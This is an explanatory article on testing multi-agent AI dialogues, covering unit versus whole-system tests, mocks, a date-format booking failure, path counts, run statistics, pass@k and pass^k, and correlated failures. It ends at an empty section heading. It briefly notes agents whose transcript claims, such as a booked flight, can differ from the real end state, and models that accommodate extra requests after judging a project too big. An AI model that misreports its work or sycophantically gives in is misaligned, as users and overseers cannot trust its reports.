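# Why AI agents that pass their own tests can fail together, and how to evaluate their dialogues

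## What a multi-agent dialogue is and what testing one agent alone means

A multi-agent dialogue is a conversation of many turns in which two or more AI agents work together to complete a task. One agent might search the web for a conference while another books the travel, or one might write code that another reviews. Developers test these systems much as they test other software, starting with the parts, which here are the individual agents. Even if every agent passes its own tests, their conversation can still end with the wrong result.

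### Agents, turns and transcripts

Each agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by its loop. The model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back in. A model that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent by this definition.

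Several agents form a system when one agent's behaviour can depend on another. Reid and colleagues call any channel that creates such a dependence a "link", whether it is a message, a structured call or a file that both agents read and edit. In a dialogue, the links carry messages.

Three arrangements are common. In a pipeline, each agent finishes its stage and passes the result to the next. In an orchestrator arrangement, one agent splits up the task, assigns the pieces to subagents and combines their results. In a peer network, agents share a channel without a leader, and each reads what the others post and decides when to contribute. Roitman (2026), in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, rates pipelines and orchestrators as easy to debug but weak when one agent fails. Peer networks are rated as harder to debug but better at coping with such a failure, and they require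 more messages.

Long exchanges between agents were still unusual in business in mid-2026, at least among the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents for sub-tasks. Some customer-service systems had a router agent pass each query to a specialist. The router typically included the whole original context, which left little room for misunderstanding.

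*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) counts one user input and one agent response as a turn. When agents talk among themselves, there may be no user, in which case a turn is one agent's contribution. The agent reads what it has received, may call tools, and sends a message. A run is one complete execution of the dialogue, and its transcript records every message, tool call and result.

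The end state of a run is the condition of the files, database or answer when the run stops, and it can differ from what the agent reports in the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Many different conversations can lead to the same end state, because a language model's output varies even when its input stays the same. Each sequence of messages and actions is a path, and the number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of turns.

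### Three levels of testing

Software engineers usually test at three levels. Unit tests check small pieces in isolation, integration tests check whether the pieces work together, and whole-system tests (also called end-to-end or acceptance tests) check the finished product from the user's side. Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, arrange these levels in a pyramid, with many tests that use few resources at the bottom and a few that use more at the top. If a test fails at one level, testing stops before the next level begins.

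In one example, a user asks about events in Munich next week. The unit test calls the event-search tool directly and checks its results. The integration test checks that the agent calls this tool with the right city and date. The acceptance test sends the user's request to the complete product, including any chatbot or speech interface around the agent.

Sources differ on where a whole agent belongs in this scheme. Roitman places it at the bottom, as a unit to test in isolation before it joins the others. Kohl and colleagues start lower, with tools and memory, and treat the agents of a multi-agent system as components whose interactions need integration tests. *Multi-Level Testing of Conversational AI Systems* (Masserini, 2026), a plan for doctoral research, has separate levels for the language component with its services, the single agent and the group. When a developer says "all unit tests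 pass", the unit can therefore be a date parser or an entire agent. The relevant unit here is the agent. A per-agent unit test gives one agent fixed inputs, with no live partner, and checks its output. A whole-system test runs all the agents together and checks the joint result.

Whole-system tests are harder to build. Masserini lists some reasons: people can phrase the same request in practically unlimited ways, several different replies can be correct, and the tester has to check actions and internal state as well as words. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds that developers lack practical tools for building realistic scenarios, checking side effects such as altered files, and replaying a failure reliably. Before deployment, some of the surrounding services may not be the real ones, so it can be unclear whether a test is end-to-end or just a large integration test.

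### What a per-agent unit test holds fixed

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the three common steps of a unit test as arrange, act and assert. To test an agent, the tester first arranges its instructions, any earlier conversation, the outputs its tools will return, and the messages that will appear to come from its partners. The agent then acts once or for a few steps. Finally, the test checks the output, for example that the agent called a certain tool with certain values or refused a request outside its role.

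The fixed inputs come from stand-ins called mocks. A mock has the same interface as a real component but returns responses the tester wrote in advance. For example, a mocked payment service accepts a payment without moving money. Mocks make tests fast, cheap and repeatable, and developers used them long before language models existed.

They can also replace the language model itself with a mock that returns a canned reply. In Roitman's example, a critic agent reviews medical recommendations. The test gives it a recommendation to administer 20 units of insulin immediately to a patient whose glucose reading is 85 milligrams per decilitre, then checks that the critic rejects the recommendation and mentions the dosage in its reason. But the canned reply already contains the rejection and the word "dosage", and the mock would return it for any recommendation. The test covers the code that turns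 the reply into a verdict and a reason, but provides no evidence about whether the critic can recognise a dangerous dose.

That code does need testing. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, built a test generator for it and found 122 bugs in widely used agent systems, 88 of them previously unknown. But a test with a mocked model supports very different conclusions from a test with a live one, and a test report may list both as passing unit tests for the critic.

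A test can also combine scripted and real model replies. In one test of a driver-assistance agent, Kohl and colleagues scripted the model's early replies to steer the conversation to a chosen point, then switched to the real model and checked that it booked an appointment for winter tyres. They also warn that an integration test reveals little about integration if every interacting component is a mock. The same caution applies to fixed partner messages in a per-agent test, because they are the tester's guess at what the partner will write.

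Studies of open-source projects suggest that developers mostly test the code around the model. Hasan and colleagues examined unit tests in 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflow code, and less than 5% went to the part where the model plans. About 1% of tests covered prompts, the written instructions that shape an agent's behaviour.

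Xiong and colleagues studied ten popular systems, five of them multi-agent, and found that all ten used mocks extensively. On average, the existing tests executed 44% of the lines in the code whose behaviour depends on the model's output. When the researchers planted small artificial faults in this code, the tests caught about a third of them.

Coverage was especially thin for orchestration, the control of the agents' workflow. Of 700 sampled decision points in this code, 98 concerned orchestration. Tests exercised every outcome for only 14 of those and never reached 62. By comparison, they fully covered 63 of the 165 decision points that handle tool calls. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls follow explicit formats and are easy to imitate, whereas orchestration depends on what happened earlier in the run.

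This is compatible with the finding that workflow code gets a large share of tests, because the two studies measure different things. Workflow code can have many tests but few for the decisions that depend on a model's output.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, report a similar pattern in 157 open-source agent projects. Tests mostly checked basic functions and rarely targeted failures across several tool calls. Developers seldom turned a risky scenario into an end-to-end check. All three studies rely on public code, so they would miss private tests that companies run on their own products.

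### What counts as an emergent failure

An emergent failure is a failure of the joint run that occurs even though each agent passes its own unit tests. Whether a failure counts as emergent therefore depends on the tests. If a developer adds a unit test that exposes the fault in one agent, the same failure becomes an ordinary defect of that agent. A project with very weak unit tests will seem to have many emergent failures. A claim of emergent failure is informative only if the unit tests are reasonable and the reader knows what they checked.

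Researchers in this field use "emergent" in two other senses. One describes abilities that appear unexpectedly in a single model, often as models grow larger. The other describes useful group behaviour that nobody programmed. Roitman mentions agents that start with no common language and develop a shared set of symbols when trained only on rewards. An emergent failure in the narrow sense need not be surprising or new.

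It also differs from an error that spreads from one agent to another. Suppose a research agent invents a source and a writing agent repeats it. The group fails, but a good test of the research agent could have caught the invention. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish single-agent failures that propagate or amplify from failures that "do not decompose across individual agents".

A difference in date format is enough to make two agents fail together. In an invented example, a user in January asks a team of two agents to find the date of a conference and book a hotel room for that night. The conference is on 3 April. A British team built the research agent and instructed it to report dates with the day first. An American team built the booking agent and instructed it to read dates with the month first. The research agent sends "03/04", and the booking agent reserves a room for 4 March.

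| Test | What the tester supplies | What the test checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent alone | A saved web page giving the date as 3 April | The agent reports "03/04" | Pass |
| Booking agent alone | A fixed message asking for a room on "03/04" | The agent calls the booking tool with month 3, day 4 | Pass |
| Format of the message | The message that passes between them | The date has two digits, a slash and two digits | Pass |
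| Both agents, order of steps | The user's request | The same agents and tools run in the same order as in a stored run | Pass |
| Both agents, end state | The user's request | The test database holds a reservation for 3 April | Fail |

Neither unit test can catch the error, because each is correct by its own convention. The research agent's test ends when the agent outputs "03/04", so it doesn't check how anyone will read the date. The booking agent's test starts with "03/04" as input, and its American author wrote the expected answer using the American convention. Even if the two teams tested every date in the year, each with its own convention, every test would pass.

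Running both agents together is necessary here but not sufficient. The fourth test in the table resembles a method Roitman recommends for regression testing, which compares the steps of a new run with those of a stored one. Roitman pairs it with a check on the final product, which is needed here because the wrong booking follows the same steps as the right one. Reading the transcript might not reveal the error either, since the booking agent could confirm a room for "03/04" and the British user would see the expected date. Checking that some reservation exists would also miss the error, so the test has to compare the date in the database with the date of the conference.

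It also needs a suitable date. A conference on 25 April would give "25/04", which has no valid American reading, so the booking agent would probably either report a problem or work out the right day. A conference on 4 April would give "04/04", which reads the same both ways. Swapping the day and month produces a valid but wrong date for only 132 days of the year, so a tester who picked one date at random would have a 36% chance of choosing one that could reveal the fault.

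This fault is easy to fix once someone has seen it. The teams can agree to write the month as a word, or the research agent can pass on the original web page, as the customer service routers do with the whole context. Either team could then write a unit test for the agreed format. But nobody would discover the need for this agreement by studying either agent's test results, because it concerns the link between the agents. In a longer dialogue, the agents may rely on many such conventions about units, who has already checked a figure, or whether "done" means drafted or sent.

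Why can agents fail together even when each one has passed good tests alone? And how can anyone test a conversation that never runs the same way twice?

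## How many paths a dialogue can take and how many runs a test needs

Even a short dialogue can take more paths than anyone could test. Suppose the speaking order is fixed and each agent has three materially different ways to continue at its turn, such as answering, asking a question or handing the task back. Two turns then give 3 × 3 = 9 paths, and ten turns give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. In general, b continuations per turn over T turns give bᵀ paths. If any of three agents may speak next, each turn has nine possibilities, and ten turns give 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion paths. At one minute per run, trying every path once would take 41 days with a fixed speaking order and about 6,600 years without one.

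### Where the branches come from

The first source of branching is the language model. It writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one at random according to probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which should make every run identical.

Agents often behave differently from run to run, even at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software problems, with ten runs per problem in each configuration. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the problems, depending on the run. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change a calculation slightly, sometimes enough to change a token, which then affects all the text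 that follows. Shorter tasks can be more repeatable. In a small test reported in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), two of four models took the same actions in all five runs at temperature zero.

Using several agents adds more sources of variation. The speaking order can vary, a search can return different pages from one day to the next, and a message can arrive before or after another agent edits a shared file. These sources also interact. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that one agent's choice of next step can depend on another agent's random output.

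Timing alone can produce a very large number of cases. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) treats every model call as deterministic, so sampling adds no variation, and uses a program to enumerate the states that a small system of agents can reach. The largest complete check covered 9.3 million distinct states. With slightly larger limits, the count passed 150 million before the check timed out at ten minutes.

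### How many paths differ in practice

The formula bᵀ counts rare paths the same as common ones. Suppose the three continuations have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% at every turn. Ten turns still allow 59,049 paths, but the most likely one accounts for 35% of runs.

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this kind of concentration in language models with a branching factor, the effective number of choices per token. They averaged the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the model's choices over the length of the text and took the exponential. Two equally likely tokens give a factor of 2, and a 95% to 5% split gives about 1.2. The same formula applied to the invented dialogue gives about 1.5 choices per turn, or 43 effective paths in total.

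Most of the reduction came from alignment tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Raw models had branching factors two to five times as high as those of their tuned versions. At the start of an output, tuning could cut the factor from 12 to 1.2. The factor also tended to fall as a text grew longer, even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

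Unexpected content could make a model's choices more varied again. In one experiment, a model received a task, a partial plan and one feedback message from its environment. Its next choices varied more when the feedback invalidated part of the plan than when everything went as expected, although the effect was small in heavily tuned models. A partner's message is also text that the model did not write, so a dialogue may restore variety that would have declined if one agent had kept writing. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment had one step and no second agent.

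The number of choices per token is also very different from the b in the path count. Even at 1.2 choices per token, a 100-token message has about 83 million effective versions, most of which presumably differ only in wording. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), which describes a training method for agents, therefore counts branches per agent step. It also avoids branching where the model is already confident, because branching there mostly produces near-duplicates.

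Counting distinct action sequences comes closer to measuring material differences. Mehta gave four models 200 questions that required searching through documents, and ran each question ten times. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per question. Ten runs can show at most ten sequences and will usually miss the rare ones, so the true number is probably higher. On the other hand, *GraphACM* (2026) notes that exact matching counts two sequences as different even if the only difference is one extra action.

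Many of these differences are harmless. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) treats all paths to the same target end state as correct. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared 1,140 runs on office tasks such as scheduling meetings. Between runs of the same task, average similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the values passed to them. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Variation in tool order was associated with failure. In the half of cases where tool order was more consistent, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% in the other half. Variation in the values had no significant association with failure.

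Whether two paths are equivalent depends on what reads the messages. Yagubyan lists date formats as an example of harmless variation. That is reasonable for one agent with tools that accept different formats, but in the hotel example a date format was enough to cause a booking for the wrong night.

Small differences in wording can also matter within a single agent. In one case from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, until one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

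### Why a recorded dialogue goes stale

Recording one good dialogue and replaying it as a test avoids the branching, but the partner's messages are fixed, so the test works only until the agent says something new. Suppose that in the recording, the research agent sends the conference date and the booking agent replies that it has reserved a room. After an update, the research agent first asks whether the hotel has a minimum stay. The recorded reply is still that a room has been reserved, which doesn't answer the question. From then on, the test reveals little about how the research agent would handle a live partner.

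*SimulatorArena* (2025) traces the use of fixed conversations in evaluation to systems that predate large language models. Testers gave those systems a human-written history and graded a single reply. Some later benchmarks have several turns but still write the user's messages in advance. But real users react to what has just happened. In the sessions behind *PersonaForge* (2026), a user simulator, people pointed out errors in 39% of multi-turn conversations, and 36% of these corrections came after the agent had used a tool.

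In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much replaying recorded user messages can distort a test result. They tested models in conversations with a simulated user who reacted to each reply, then looked for cases where one model passed and another failed. When they gave the failing model the user messages recorded with the passing one, 45.8% of the failures became passes. When they gave the passing model the messages recorded with the failing one, 54.2% of the passes became failures. Only 3.6% of results changed when they gave a model the messages from its own earlier conversation.

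The researchers chose pairs that disagreed, so these percentages would not apply to all recorded tests. The partner was also a user rather than a second agent. Still, the comparison with the 3.6% suggests that a recording works fairly well while the agent stays the same, but less well after the agent changes, which is when developers mostly need regression tests. A live partner avoids the mismatch but brings back the branching.

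### How errors grow with length

In a long dialogue, an early mistake can also cause later ones. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied this problem in programs that learn by copying an expert, for example in a racing game. Such a program's actions determine which situations it meets next, so a small mistake can lead it into a situation the expert never met, where it has no example to follow.

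The result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the copy departs from the expert with probability ε at each step of the expert's own route. Each step carries a penalty of at most 1. Over H steps, the copy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows in proportion to εH², up to a maximum of H.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the losses of an agent trained by imitation can grow faster than the length of its task. If the agent errs with probability ε at each step, it makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case it never recovers and, in a task of H steps, loses the remaining H − t + 1. A longer task therefore has more steps where the first mistake can happen and more steps to lose after it. With an error rate of 1% per turn, an agent that never recovers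 loses an average of 0.53 turns in a dialogue of 10 turns, 1.97 in one of 20 and 7.2 in one of 40, so each doubling of the length multiplies the loss by almost four. An agent that recovers immediately from every mistake would lose an average of only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 turns.

The square comes from adding up losses over all the steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general bound, in which the lost reward grows with ε times H times the largest total reward available. If a test only checks whether the end state is right, that total is 1 and the bound grows in proportion to the length. In the example, the chance of at least one mistake is 9.6% over 10 turns and 18% over 20.

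Foster and colleagues also show that quadratic growth can be avoided in some settings. The bound is tight for certain worst cases, but growth can be linear if mistakes are recoverable and the expert corrects the learner during practice. For some kinds of expert, changing the training objective is enough to avoid quadratic growth.

These proofs concern training, and none models two agents in conversation, but the mismatch between the test and the real task carries over. A per-agent unit test measures the error rate on messages the tester wrote, whereas in a live dialogue the agent also faces the consequences of its own and its partners' earlier mistakes. Agents that ask for clarification may recover, while agents that accept whatever they receive are closer to the worst case.

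The available experiments are consistent with this but don't establish a growth rate. *ARIA* (2026), a system that tests the screens in cars, repeated six scenarios five times each. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, and those with more than seven were less stable. Chen and colleagues found that many failed conversations became passes when the model received all the same facts in one prompt. In the failed conversations, models often identified early that a project was too big, then accommodated one extra request after another and eventually wrote a plan for it.

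### How many runs a test needs

Sampling works well for measuring a system's average success rate, even if the system has billions of paths. As in an opinion poll, precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. For a success rate p and n runs, the 95% margin of error is about 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which does not include the number of paths. If 80 of 100 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 72% to 88%. With four times as many runs and the same success rate, it narrows to roughly 76% to 84%.

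The runs need to be independent, and their mix of requests and partners has to resemble what the system will encounter in use. Repeating the same requests does not replace testing new ones. If some requests always succeed and the rest always fail, we learn no more about the next request by running each one ten times than by running each one once.

Comparing two versions of a system takes more runs than many evaluators use. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the score from a single pass through the 500 problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten passes. To detect a 2-point improvement with 80% probability, an evaluator would typically need about nine passes per version. Detecting a 1-point improvement would take 36. When Mehta repeatedly drew one run per question for each of the four models, 29% of the resulting rankings differed from the ranking based on all the runs.

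Rare failures are much harder to measure. If a failure has probability q, the chance that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. After 100 clean runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. For any large number n of clean runs, this 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

| Runs, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure at least once |
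|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 95% |

In a service that handles 10,000 requests a day, a 1-in-1,000 failure would occur about ten times a day, yet 100 test runs would probably miss it. Dialogues can easily produce failures this rare. In the invented example with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, a fault that appears only when the least likely continuation occurs at both turn 3 and turn 4 would affect one run in 2,500.

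Simulated partners can make the problem worse. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) observe in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* that they tend to give likely, cooperative replies, so repeated runs produce similar openings and seldom reach the failures that follow unusual ones. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, two full runs per task exposed failures in 37 tasks, while four and six runs each exposed failures in 40. Restarting dialogues from a chosen turn with a different user reply exposed failures in more tasks.

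### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs of the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose a team of agents succeeds in eight of ten runs. Those ten runs form 45 pairs. At least one run succeeds in 44 of the pairs, so the estimate of pass@2 is 98%. Both runs succeed in 28 of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62%. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates these figures for each task and averages them.

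Pass@k suits work that someone can check and repeat, such as code with a reliable test. Pass^k is more relevant when every run has consequences. For example, if agents book the wrong hotel room, the user is stuck with that booking even if another attempt would have succeeded.

The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 can be large. One coding agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of problems in an average run. With five runs per problem, it solved 52.9% at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). The average alone is not enough to calculate these figures. If every problem had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The measured values are closer together because the agent solved some problems almost every time and others hardly ever.

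In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) found a similar spread in a system deployed at Adobe that answers questions about product documentation. They asked each of 739 questions ten times. The system found the right page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9%. Finding that page is an imperfect measure of whether the answer is correct, since another page may also contain the answer.

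They also looked for the step at which pairs of runs with different answers first diverged. In 44% of these pairs, the runs diverged at the document search, and often the only initial difference was how many searches the agent launched at once. In 18%, the runs followed the same steps and differed only in the final text. Unlike a success rate, these records help a developer decide what to make more predictable.

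### Choosing which paths to run

None of these calculations identifies the paths that matter. If a tester ran the hotel request 3,000 times for a conference on 25 April and every booking was correct, the failure rate for that request would very probably be below 0.1%. The next user, whose conference is on 3 April, would still get a room for the wrong night. The path count doesn't help either, since bᵀ counts a swapped date like any other continuation.

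Repeating the same request shows only the variation that the agents themselves produce. The tester must suspect that dates are a problem before varying the date.

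## Proofs and models of why sound parts do not guarantee a sound whole

Testing the agents separately would avoid most of this branching, but it is enough only if good results for each agent imply a good result for the team. Software engineers studied that inference for ordinary programs long before language models existed. Several proofs show that it fails in general, but each relies on its own assumptions, some of which fit conversations poorly.

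### Adequate tests of the parts

An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a program has had enough testing. Statement adequacy, for example, requires the tests to execute every statement in the program at least once. *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) proposed eight axioms for such criteria. The last, anticomposition, concerns two programs, P and Q, where Q takes P's output as its input. For some P and Q, a set of tests is adequate for P and the outputs P produces on those tests are adequate for Q, but the tests are not adequate for P followed by Q.

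Per-agent unit tests usually start from a weaker position, since Q in the axiom has at least processed real output from P.

Weyuker's example uses path adequacy, which requires the tests to take every route through a program. Program P outputs 0 for numbers below 11 and 1 for all others. Program Q takes P's output and returns 0 if it is 0, and 1 otherwise. The inputs 10 and 11 take both routes through P and produce 0 and 1, which take both routes through Q. But because P and Q have two routes each, the combined program has four, and the tests take only two of them. The gap is harmless here because no input can take the other two.

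In larger programs, many of the untested combinations can occur. Kaiser and Perry (1988) argue in *INFUSE Test Management* that if P has p paths and Q has q, the combined program can have as many as p × q. With 20 paths each, 20 tests might cover both programs separately, but the pair could have 400 paths.

A new combination matters when one part changes something that the other relies on. In Kaiser and Perry's example, one routine clears a window on a screen and another fills it with a picture. Both work, but what the user sees depends on which runs last. They add that parts which call each other repeatedly can change each other's context in more complex ways than stand-ins do in isolated tests. Agents in a dialogue change each other's context at every turn, because each message becomes part of the context for the next reply. Kaiser and Perry conclude that integration testing is always necessary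 in addition to unit testing.

Weyuker notes that statement adequacy is an exception to anticomposition. If the tests execute every statement in P, and P's outputs cause every statement in Q to execute, then the combined run executes every statement in both. The axioms concern which inputs the tests cover, not whether the expected answers are right, so they don't address the fault in the hotel example.

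Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, points out that the axiom states only that bad cases exist, so it describes the worst case rather than the usual one. It also assumes that the programs run in sequence. Rosenblum instead defines adequate tests for a component by the inputs that the larger system will send it. A test may execute a line of code with an input the system never sends, and miss the inputs it does send. This definition comes closer to the problem with agents, but to apply it a tester would need to know what an agent's partners will write.

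### Multiplying pass rates

People often estimate a team's reliability by multiplying its agents' pass rates. Five agents that each pass 95% of the time would then all succeed in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of runs. This assumes that their failures are independent, meaning that one agent's failure does not change the chance that another fails.

Without assuming independence, five agents that each fail in 5% of runs can all succeed together in anywhere from 75% to 95% of runs. The rate is 75% if no two agents ever fail in the same run, because the failures then affect 25% of runs. It is 95% if all five always fail together. These limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The range between them is narrow for very reliable agents but so wide for mediocre ones that it is almost useless.

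| Pass rate of each of five agents | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the assumption that agents pass or fail independently. In one condition, an agent handed its work to a second agent on 6,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy. Both agents ran the model mistral-small-24b, and a program checked each agent's result. The first agent passed 60.6% of the tasks and the second 62.9%. If their results were independent, both would have passed about 38% of the tasks, but both passed 59.7%.

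Multiplying the two pass rates gives the right answer if the second agent's rate is measured on tasks that the first agent has passed. In this experiment that rate was 98.6%, and 60.6% × 98.6% is 59.7%. But a tester can only measure that rate by giving the second agent real work from the first.

Even the range from 75% to 95% assumes that each agent still passes 95% of the time on the inputs its partners produce, which is the weakest part of the calculation. As the second agent, mistral-small-24b failed 37% of tasks when the first agent was a copy of itself, but only 5.9% of tasks from the same generators when the first agent was the stronger model grok-4.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the change to cleaner input. The second agent's pass rate therefore depends on which agent goes first, and a unit test with invented messages could have produced yet another figure.

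A small change in the inputs can push a team's success rate below the minimum calculated from its unit tests. Suppose that each of the five agents passes 95% of its unit tests, but 10% of the messages it receives in a live dialogue are of a kind the tests left out, and it handles only half of those correctly. Each agent's live pass rate is then 90.5%. If failures are independent, the team succeeds in 61% of runs. The lower bound falls from 75% to 52.5%.

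The calculation also assumes that the team succeeds exactly when every agent passes. In the hotel example, the product and both bounds are 100%, yet the booking is wrong. A team can also succeed when one agent fails, if a later agent corrects the mistake. A team of agents that each pass 95% of the time could then succeed more than 95% of the time.

### When agents fail together

Shared failures help a chain, where every agent has to succeed, because the same number of individual failures affects fewer runs. They are harmful when one agent is there to catch another's mistakes. In the experiment, the two agents failed together on 36.3% of the tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

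Reliability engineers often describe this with a beta-factor model, which splits each part's failures into those with a common cause and those with separate causes. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply it to three agents that answer the same question and vote. The vote goes wrong when at least two agents fail. If the most reliable agent fails with probability θ, and a fraction γ of its failures has a common cause, then that cause makes all three agents fail together with probability γθ. The model treats the remaining failures as independent.

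The component that combines the votes can also fail. If it fails with probability v, and the agents produce a wrong majority with probability m, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)m. Adding more agents can't reduce this below v.

Suppose that each agent fails 10% of the time:

| Share of failures with a common cause | System failure rate if the voting component never fails | System failure rate if it fails 5% of the time |
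|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Half | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| All | 10.0% | 14.5% |

With half the failures in common and a voting component that fails 5% of the time, three agents are slightly worse than one.

Tunctürk and colleagues tried the model on a system that reads official web pages about chemicals and lists the hazard statements for each substance. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times. One made no mistakes, another made 7 and the third made 30. Majority voting masked 36 of these 37 errors. The one wrong result came after a service error removed one model's answer. The remaining two had to agree, and one of them had omitted a hazard statement.

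The estimated failure rate was 3.6% to 6.2% for the voting system and 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model alone. Voting protected against the weakest model but gave no clear advantage over the best one. Raising the assumed failure rate of the voting component from 0.1% to 5% moved the system's range to 8.3–10.8%, so its lower end was no longer below the middle model's. A common cause of failure had less effect because the best model failed so rarely that the models had few failures to share. However, the researchers chose both of these inputs rather than measuring them, and the sample of nine substances was small.

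Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two mistral-small-24b agents failed together. When at least one agent failed a task, both failed it 90% of the time, compared with about 24% expected if their failures were independent. Some of this overlap could come from the handoff, since the second agent works with the first one's mistakes. But copies of one model also tend to make similar choices, and the researchers found strongly correlated failures between agents that worked in parallel and never saw each other's output.

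Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but it was still 79% with a model from another vendor. Whether the second model came from the same vendor or a different one made no consistent difference.

A beta-factor model suits agents that answer separately. In a dialogue, one agent can persuade another to accept its mistake, so the second agent's failure is neither independent nor due to a common cause. The split between common and separate causes would then depend on the order in which the agents speak.

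### Certifying a team without assuming independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues also show how to calculate a minimum success rate for a team without assuming anything about how its failures are related. Each agent first gets a behavioural contract, which lists the conditions that must hold when it starts, strict rules it must never break, rules it may break briefly if it recovers, and limits on its authority, such as a spending cap. A program checks whether each agent kept its strict rules on each task. The tester then counts how often each agent passed, each pair passed the same task and, if possible, each group of three did.

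Suppose that three agents each pass 60% of tasks, that any two of them both pass 46.5%, and that the team succeeds only on tasks that all three pass. The individual rates alone would allow the team's success rate to be anything from 0% to 60%. The first agent shares 46.5% of all tasks with the second and 46.5% with the third. Both sets of shared tasks fall within the 60% that the first agent passes, so they must overlap by at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of all tasks. The team therefore succeeds on at least 33% of tasks and at most 46.5%.

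For larger groups, a computer solves the same problem by linear programming. It considers every possible pattern of passes and failures and finds the lowest team success rate compatible with the counts. The method first adds a margin of error to each count, so that the minimum holds with a chosen level of confidence.

In real data from four agents on 717 tasks, all four passed together on 53.3% of tasks. The counts for single agents and pairs guaranteed a minimum of 24.6%, and adding the groups of three raised it to 41.2%. A 95% lower confidence bound calculated directly from the 717 joint results would be about 50%. It is therefore better to measure the whole team directly when it can be run, as Bhardwaj and colleagues also recommend. Their method is for cases where the joint result is missing but records exist for smaller groups.

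Bhardwaj and colleagues show that estimating a team's success rate with a standard statistical model of correlated failures can become more misleading as data accumulate. In the example with three agents, a common model gives 39%, but the true figure could be 33% with exactly the same individual and pair rates. They simulated that case and calculated a minimum success rate that was supposed to be correct 95% of the time. It was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in 1% of trials with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

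The safer method has demanding requirements:

- The test tasks must be independent of each other and resemble those in real use.
- The result applies only to the same models in the same arrangement, so an upgrade to one agent invalidates it.
- A program must be able to decide whether each agent did its part.
- The number of patterns doubles with each additional component, from 16 for four agents to about a million for twenty.

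Dialogue makes the last two requirements harder to meet. The method assumes that work flows in one direction, whereas agents in a dialogue reply to each other. A tester could treat each turn as a separate component, but a 20-turn dialogue would then have about a million patterns, and each turn would need its own definition of success. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only retail and finance tasks and list open-ended dialogue as untested.

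### Safe agents that form an unsafe team

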